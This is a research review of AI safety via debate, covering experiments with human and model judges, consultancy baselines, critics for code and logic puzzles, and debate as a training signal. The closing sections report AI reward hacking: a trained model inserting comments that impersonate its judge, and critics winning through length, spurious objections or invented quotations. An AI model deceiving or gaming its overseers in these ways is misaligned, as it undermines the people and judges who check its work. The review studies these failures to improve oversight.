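In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training a model by having two copies argue before a human judge and rewarding the copy that the judge prefers. In one example, Alice argues for a holiday in Alaska and Bob for one in Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last disputed point, and doesn't have to think of the passport problem or weigh every argument for each place.

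The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater facing an equally capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question but also give a theoretical reason for hope. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 30 steps they disagree about a single number. The judge can settle the dispute by checking that number, whereas counting all the primes alone would take far too long.

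This argument requires debaters who play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original scheme could also require an honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation, and design versions that avoid this.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues used images. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Only the debaters could see the whole image, which the researchers describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Most later experiments with language use the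 same substitution. They usually also leave out the training and test only whether a debate helps the judge.

### Early results with human writers

The standard experiment uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Two debaters can read the story, and one defends the right answer while the other defends a tempting wrong one. The judge sees only their arguments and some short quotations, which software checks against the text. General knowledge is little help to the judge because the stories are fiction.

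The first tests with these questions gave the judge some access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers defended each answer with a short argument and up to three extracts. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question to read whatever they liked. About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting answer. On those, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and extracts, and 71.7% with the story, extracts and arguments. Adding extracts seems to have improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further.

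*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals because the writers had not previously seen each other's arguments. Judges now had up to five minutes and could also abstain. When the scoring gave them little reason to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both the arguments and the rebuttals, which was not a significant difference. These null results come from short written exchanges before a judge who can look things up, which leaves less for a debate to add.

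### Skilled people and GPT-4

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of their 19 participants were members of a university debate team. They also introduced consultancy as the baseline, in which a consultant who had read the story was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

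| Debaters or consultants | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

With human debaters, the 10-point gain was just significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% interval of about 0 to 21 points. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the study and the participants changed over time. With GPT-4, debate had no detectable advantage.

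The difference between people and GPT-4 came partly from people being better at lying. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges caught GPT-4 far more often. They were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also debated poorly, quoting less than half as much of the story per round as people did and often repeating quotations. Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more useful as models improved at both arguing and deceiving.

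### More persuasive models

The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear gain with model debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo and improved its arguments by sampling 16 for each turn and having a model choose the one most likely to persuade a judge. That model did not know which answer was right. These are the accuracies of judges who could not read the story:

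| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge's 48% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which suggests that it had not memorised the answers in training. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%. The researchers limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words in total, which is a sensible way to match resources here because scalable oversight is meant to save the judge's attention.

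The human results rest on 953 judgments about only 47 questions, so the sample is smaller than it looks. (The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.) But debate also beat consultancy in every preliminary round that included both, each with different questions. This makes the gain over consultancy much more convincing than the one from 2023.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether better debaters help the judge or mislead it. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models, then had each version debate a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasive debaters were better at defending either answer, but the gain was larger for the right answer. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

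This is some of the best evidence for the assumption that lies are harder to defend. But developers had trained all of these models to be honest. In Khan and colleagues' study, debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so the researchers chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted the prompts to reduce this. Even so, part of the advantage for the truth may come from the models' reluctance or inability to lie well, and a model trained to deceive might not have the same weakness.

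### Trained debaters and stronger baselines

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came closer to the 2018 proposal by training the debaters. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate earlier debates. They then had it debate copies of itself and trained it further to favour speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. They also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing too readily with consultants. Self-play raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points on 433 questions, although the debaters' training never used the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge had no detectable effect on accuracy.

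The study's other contribution was two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with a single consultant, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. The 9-point gain over a single consultant therefore splits into three parts:

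77 − 68 = (72 − 68) + (75 − 72) + (77 − 75) = 4 + 3 + 2

Hearing a case for each answer adds 4 points, and comparing the cases side by side adds 3. Everything else that distinguishes debate, including the chance to reply to an opponent, accounts for only the remaining 2 points, a difference that is hard to distinguish from noise with 433 questions.

Even those 2 points may not come from rebuttals, because the judge was just as accurate when Arnesen and colleagues ran debates with one speech per side, in which neither debater could respond to the other. The gain more likely comes from the training. Debaters who had trained against an opponent used 96% more quoted words than before self-play, while trained consultants became repetitive. The debaters' success with the trained judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o, against 0.51 for consultants, so they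 had probably not just learned one judge's quirks.

Debate's gain over a single consultant has therefore replicated with two kinds of model debater and with both human and model judges. Its gain over two independent consultants is small and uncertain. Neither Michael et al. nor Khan et al. included that baseline, so nobody knows how much of their larger gains would remain against two consultants.

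### Why a single assigned consultant is a weak baseline

A short calculation shows how much the single-consultant score depends on the judge's willingness to agree. Let h be the share of consultants with the right answer whom the judge believes, and d the share of consultants with the wrong answer whom the judge believes. If half the consultants have the wrong answer, then

accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½(h − d)

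A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, however good the consultants are. Arnesen and colleagues note that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At 90% agreement, a judge can score at most 60%, by believing every honest consultant and 80% of the dishonest ones. Much of the 22-point gap between consultancy and debate for that model judge may therefore reflect its tendency to agree. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes such baselines as situations that can induce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

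If the consultant chose which answer to defend, and chose correctly 90% of the time, the same judge would score 92% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) without being any better at spotting errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak, and they use open consultancy instead.

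But there is a good reason to assign answers. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the model has learned to argue persuasively whether or not it is right. With open consultancy, a high score may show only that the consultant is usually right, which doesn't reassure a supervisor who worries about the cases where it is wrong. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) addresses this by running each one-sided protocol twice, once for each answer, and measuring how much better the model scores when it argues for the truth, which is close to measuring h − d directly.

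Comparing debate with assigned consultancy tests whether an opponent protects the judge from a model arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. On hidden stories, an opponent usually does. The comparison with open consultancy tests whether debate beats asking the stronger model for its answer and reasons. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people often use AI this way, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Gains over assigned consultancy don't show that debate would improve on this practice.

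### Finding evidence or judging it

Hiding the text also makes the results harder to interpret, because a judge who can't read the story will benefit from anyone who supplies the right passage, whether or not the debate helps the judge reason about it.

Several results suggest that most of debate's benefit comes from quotations. Parrish and colleagues found that extracts helped but arguments did not. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Extra rounds of debate did not help model judges either, and weaker ones became less accurate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which they take as a sign that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence.

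In the experiments with skilled people, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultations, even though debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%), so the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. The difference came from which passages the judges saw. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultations, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate has a strong reason to supply that evidence. But two consultants arguing opposite sides would often supply it too, even without reading each other's arguments, so this supports hearing both sides, but not necessarily rebuttal.

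Rebuttal may still matter when the debaters are good at it. Judges rated human debaters at 2.5 out of 5 for engaging with their opponents' arguments, and GPT-4 at 1.6. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a capable opponent fails to refute it, which would explain why human debaters needed fewer quotations. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their judge ignored good rebuttals or their small model wrote poor ones. Testing double consultancy with skilled people or current models would help settle whether skilled rebuttal matters.

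Supporters of the design can reply that finding evidence is part of the job. The hidden story represents what a stronger system knows and its supervisor does not. People who oversee such a system will often face far more material than they can read, so a method that shows them the decisive 3.5% would be valuable even if it did not improve their reasoning. The earlier argument about information also implies that messages should help most when the reader lacks evidence that the writers have.

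This reply is sound for gaps in knowledge, but it does not cover gaps in ability. A stronger model may reach its answer through reasoning that the judge cannot follow, and have no sentence to quote in support. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differed from their judges only in access to information. They also expect debate to need some kind of verifiable evidence, because a debater who could not be checked could invent a version of the story that makes the wrong answer right. Much of what a model knows comes from its training and has no source that a tool could check.

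### Tests with newer models

The debaters in these hidden-text studies were models from 2023 and 2024, which are far behind the best current models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested debate across a wider range of models on four sets of questions, including QuALITY. On three of the four, judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' general ability made little difference. This supports the finding by Khan and colleagues that stronger judges are more accurate, but not their finding that stronger debaters help the judge. However, Khan and colleagues measured debaters' strength by persuasiveness, not general ability. Engels and colleagues also measured who won the debates, not whether debate beat consultancy.

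In other recent studies, the judge could read the full text of each problem. Elasky and colleagues used code and logic puzzles, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on mathematics problems.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges who lacked expertise, without using a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

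The improvement is encouraging, but the judges who read debates started lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. Based on the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges and the consultancy group about 80. With 92 judges, the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group's final 9-point lead over the consultancy group has a 95% interval of about 15 points either way.

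Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. When not told to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Both already knew most of the answers, so their knowledge gap was much smaller than that of a judge who has never seen the story.

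## Debate before a judge who sees the same evidence

When the judge can read the whole problem, debaters have to make the answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the line of a proof that fails, rather than just find the right passage. These experiments therefore come closer to a real gap in ability between debaters and judge, which hiding a text from the judge only imitates. They also allow a more demanding baseline, in which the judge reads the same problem and answers alone.

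### Debate against the judge alone

The broadest test is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which turned nine benchmarks into choices between the right answer and a wrong one, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, science, logic, arithmetic and questions with images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

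Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak baseline. With a hidden text, debate also beat the judge alone for every judge except the weakest, though letting the judge read the text worked best of all. With nothing hidden, the results on the five text-only tasks depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
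|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The one gain would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing four judges. The difference on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, was not significant either.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. Debate may therefore help only when the judge is weaker than the debaters but able to learn from their arguments. The two judges that met both conditions showed a small benefit or none. Training might improve their judging, since developers usually train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

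Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy, and neither did choosing the most persuasive of four arguments for each turn. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered its accuracy or had no significant effect, perhaps because the judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found, and mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

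### When the model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy by selecting the consultancies where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. They did the same for debates, treating one debater as the supervised model and the other as its opponent. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time.

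Judges tended to believe a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent also argued, they caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected a few more of the right ones. On tasks where judges saw all the evidence, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as without it, and the weaker judges were less accurate with it.

As with self-correction, the net effect depends on how often the first answer was right. If the model is right 84% of the time, debate improves the judge's overall accuracy only if it gains more than 5.25 points on wrong answers for every point it loses on right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, it has to gain more than 19. An opponent can therefore make the judge less accurate on average even if it exposes most of the mistakes. Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards a mistake,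 whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

*Confirmation bias* reports a similar pattern in 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question a chatbot that they knew was usually right, and half first read an argument for each answer. The chatbot alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who read both arguments were right on 73% and the others on 69%, and the preregistered tests found no benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. They were also slightly worse at judging how confident to be.

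### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues dropped assigned sides. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker judge then rules on whether it is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic. The tests used 976 programming problems and the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and software could check every solution.

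The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For each verdict ("correct" or "incorrect"), the F1 score is

F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m)

where c is the number of solutions that rightly received the verdict, f the number that wrongly received it, and m the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

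Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models:

| Problems | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

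In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The critic had no advantage with GPT-OSS and only a 0.7-point advantage with the smaller Qwen pair. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the transcripts reviewed. GPT-OSS-20B did so in at least 67% of them without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It tended to summarise the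 disagreement without resolving it.

Five pairs cannot establish this as a rule. If three pairs succeed and two fail, an unrelated measure would rank all three successes above both failures one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The two conditions also failed in the same pairs, so the data cannot show whether both matter. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, adds a mathematics test and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The paper, by contrast, reports that a judge's raw capability did not predict which pairs succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself but still benefited from the critic.

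Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This agrees with the 2024 study, which found no effect from extra rounds, and with the hidden-text experiments in which one speech per side worked as well as several. The benefit of debate seems to come from a single independent review.

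The extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain on code. Adding a second consultant raised the score by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair, apparently relative to a single consultant. The study did not include this check for the logic puzzles, which provided two of the three successes.

A more basic limit is that the judges in the successful pairs scored within 3 points of the critic, so a supervisor who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The judge is there in case the critic is untrustworthy, but this experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead.

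### People with mistaken beliefs

Human judges may already believe something false about the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the people held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o either argued both for and against each claim or acted as an assigned consultant, and the judges could ask it questions. The researchers gave the model scientific sources it could cite, so it had some evidence that the judges did not.

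| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Its final lead over consultancy was clear for mainstream judges, but the 4.7-point lead for sceptical judges was not significant (p = 0.2). Each protocol had 448 sessions, but many came from the same people, so the effective sample is smaller than 448.

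Much of the 10-point overall lead depends on the consultant being assigned a side. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it did not, calculated from the counts that Rahman and colleagues report. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, one that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate. The break-even point is probably somewhat higher, since the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder for the judge too.

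Human judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

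### How much of the gain is movement towards 50%

Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the rise could therefore have come from people abandoning a bad guess and guessing again.

The study collected judgments from 507 people in five conditions. In two of the conditions, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question with other people or with two models. The table gives their answers before that discussion, with numbers of people calculated from the published percentages:

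| Condition | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, tested on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |
| Debate before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

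If all 92 judges in the main debate condition had ignored the debate and guessed again, their expected accuracy would have been 50%, which would account for 8.7 points of the 16.3-point gain. But only 23 of them changed their answer. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points, because more judges started out wrong. In fact, 35% of the judges with wrong answers switched, compared with 11% of those with right answers. A difference that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

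Pooling the three conditions in which people answered the same question before and after a debate gives a more reliable estimate. The accuracy of these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). They started close to 50%, so movement towards 50% can explain very little of this gain. The 16-point gain in the main condition was probably inflated by an unusually low start.

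The comparison with consultancy is uncertain. Accuracy changed by about 13 points more with debate than with a consultant, but only 80 people had a consultant, and the interval around that difference includes zero. There was also no control group that answered twice without reading any arguments. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% but did not improve their accuracy.

Debate also left many mistakes uncorrected. Among the 45 people in the main condition who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below chance. Discussion after the debate barely changed the accuracy of the groups of people, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their members' average confidence increased.

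### Mixed results for model judges

The models already knew most of the facts in this study, so Carro and colleagues also told them to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic. With these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall. Its accuracy after a debate rose slightly when it had the true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. The models had instructions both to keep to the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results partly measure how each model balanced the two.

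The three small models tested without an assigned belief all became less accurate after a debate. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This resembles the result for Gemma 7B in 2024 and supports the idea that a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate.

### Arguments that exploit a judge's biases

Even if the truth is usually easier to defend, a debater may win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study with 369 people. Two models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The judges had not read the story, so the experiment does not quite match a debate in which the judge sees the same evidence as the debaters, but the biases it examines could affect any human judge.

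The researchers rewrote one side's speeches by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or repeating early information so that it would dominate the judge's thinking. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of the manipulated debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. People shifted towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

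An effect of this size could matter in training, where a model would have many chances to discover what wins. But Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so manipulations that weren't screened this way might have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. Recognising the manipulation may also weaken it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, people who already doubted that side may have been more likely to call it biased.

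Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the study used only four mysteries, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The difference could just as well be because the two mysteries in which it spoke first were easier.

### Debate as a training signal

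Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments so far only prompt models to argue. Training changes the problem because each debater adapts to whatever the judge rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge scores the answers of the model being trained. That model may learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking, so its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse.

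Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the vote, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

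Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less as training continued. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained them. Its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model stayed close to its peak accuracy. These are the highest accuracies on new problems:

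| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by only 2 points, but that is 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. The stability matters more, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training. Debate training took longer to reach its peak and used more computation per step. Longer training would not have helped the baseline, which was already getting worse, but the extra computation might have been enough for a better judge.

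The critic could also hack the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Liu and colleagues planted this bias, among others, in their human experiment, but here the critic learned to exploit it through training. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default.

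Wells and colleagues (2026) saw more of that outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells's group also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the hacking worsened as training continued. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells's group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton's group used harder problems and a more capable model. The studies differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference kept the judge reliable in one and not in the other.

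Rebuttals may also help more in training than when a judge reads a single debate. With the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer answer the critic. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic often won by bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal kept the judge more reliable and almost restored the accuracy the model had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. However, the proposer responded to the bluffs with capital letters and accusations.

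The critic's rewards seem to have affected its behaviour more than its instructions did. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws, but by late in training it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only when the solution lost votes. A separate experiment used the true answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and the critic improved only slowly. When trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. Persuading a weaker judge of the correct verdict was therefore harder for the critic than reaching it, even in mathematics, where every answer could be checked.
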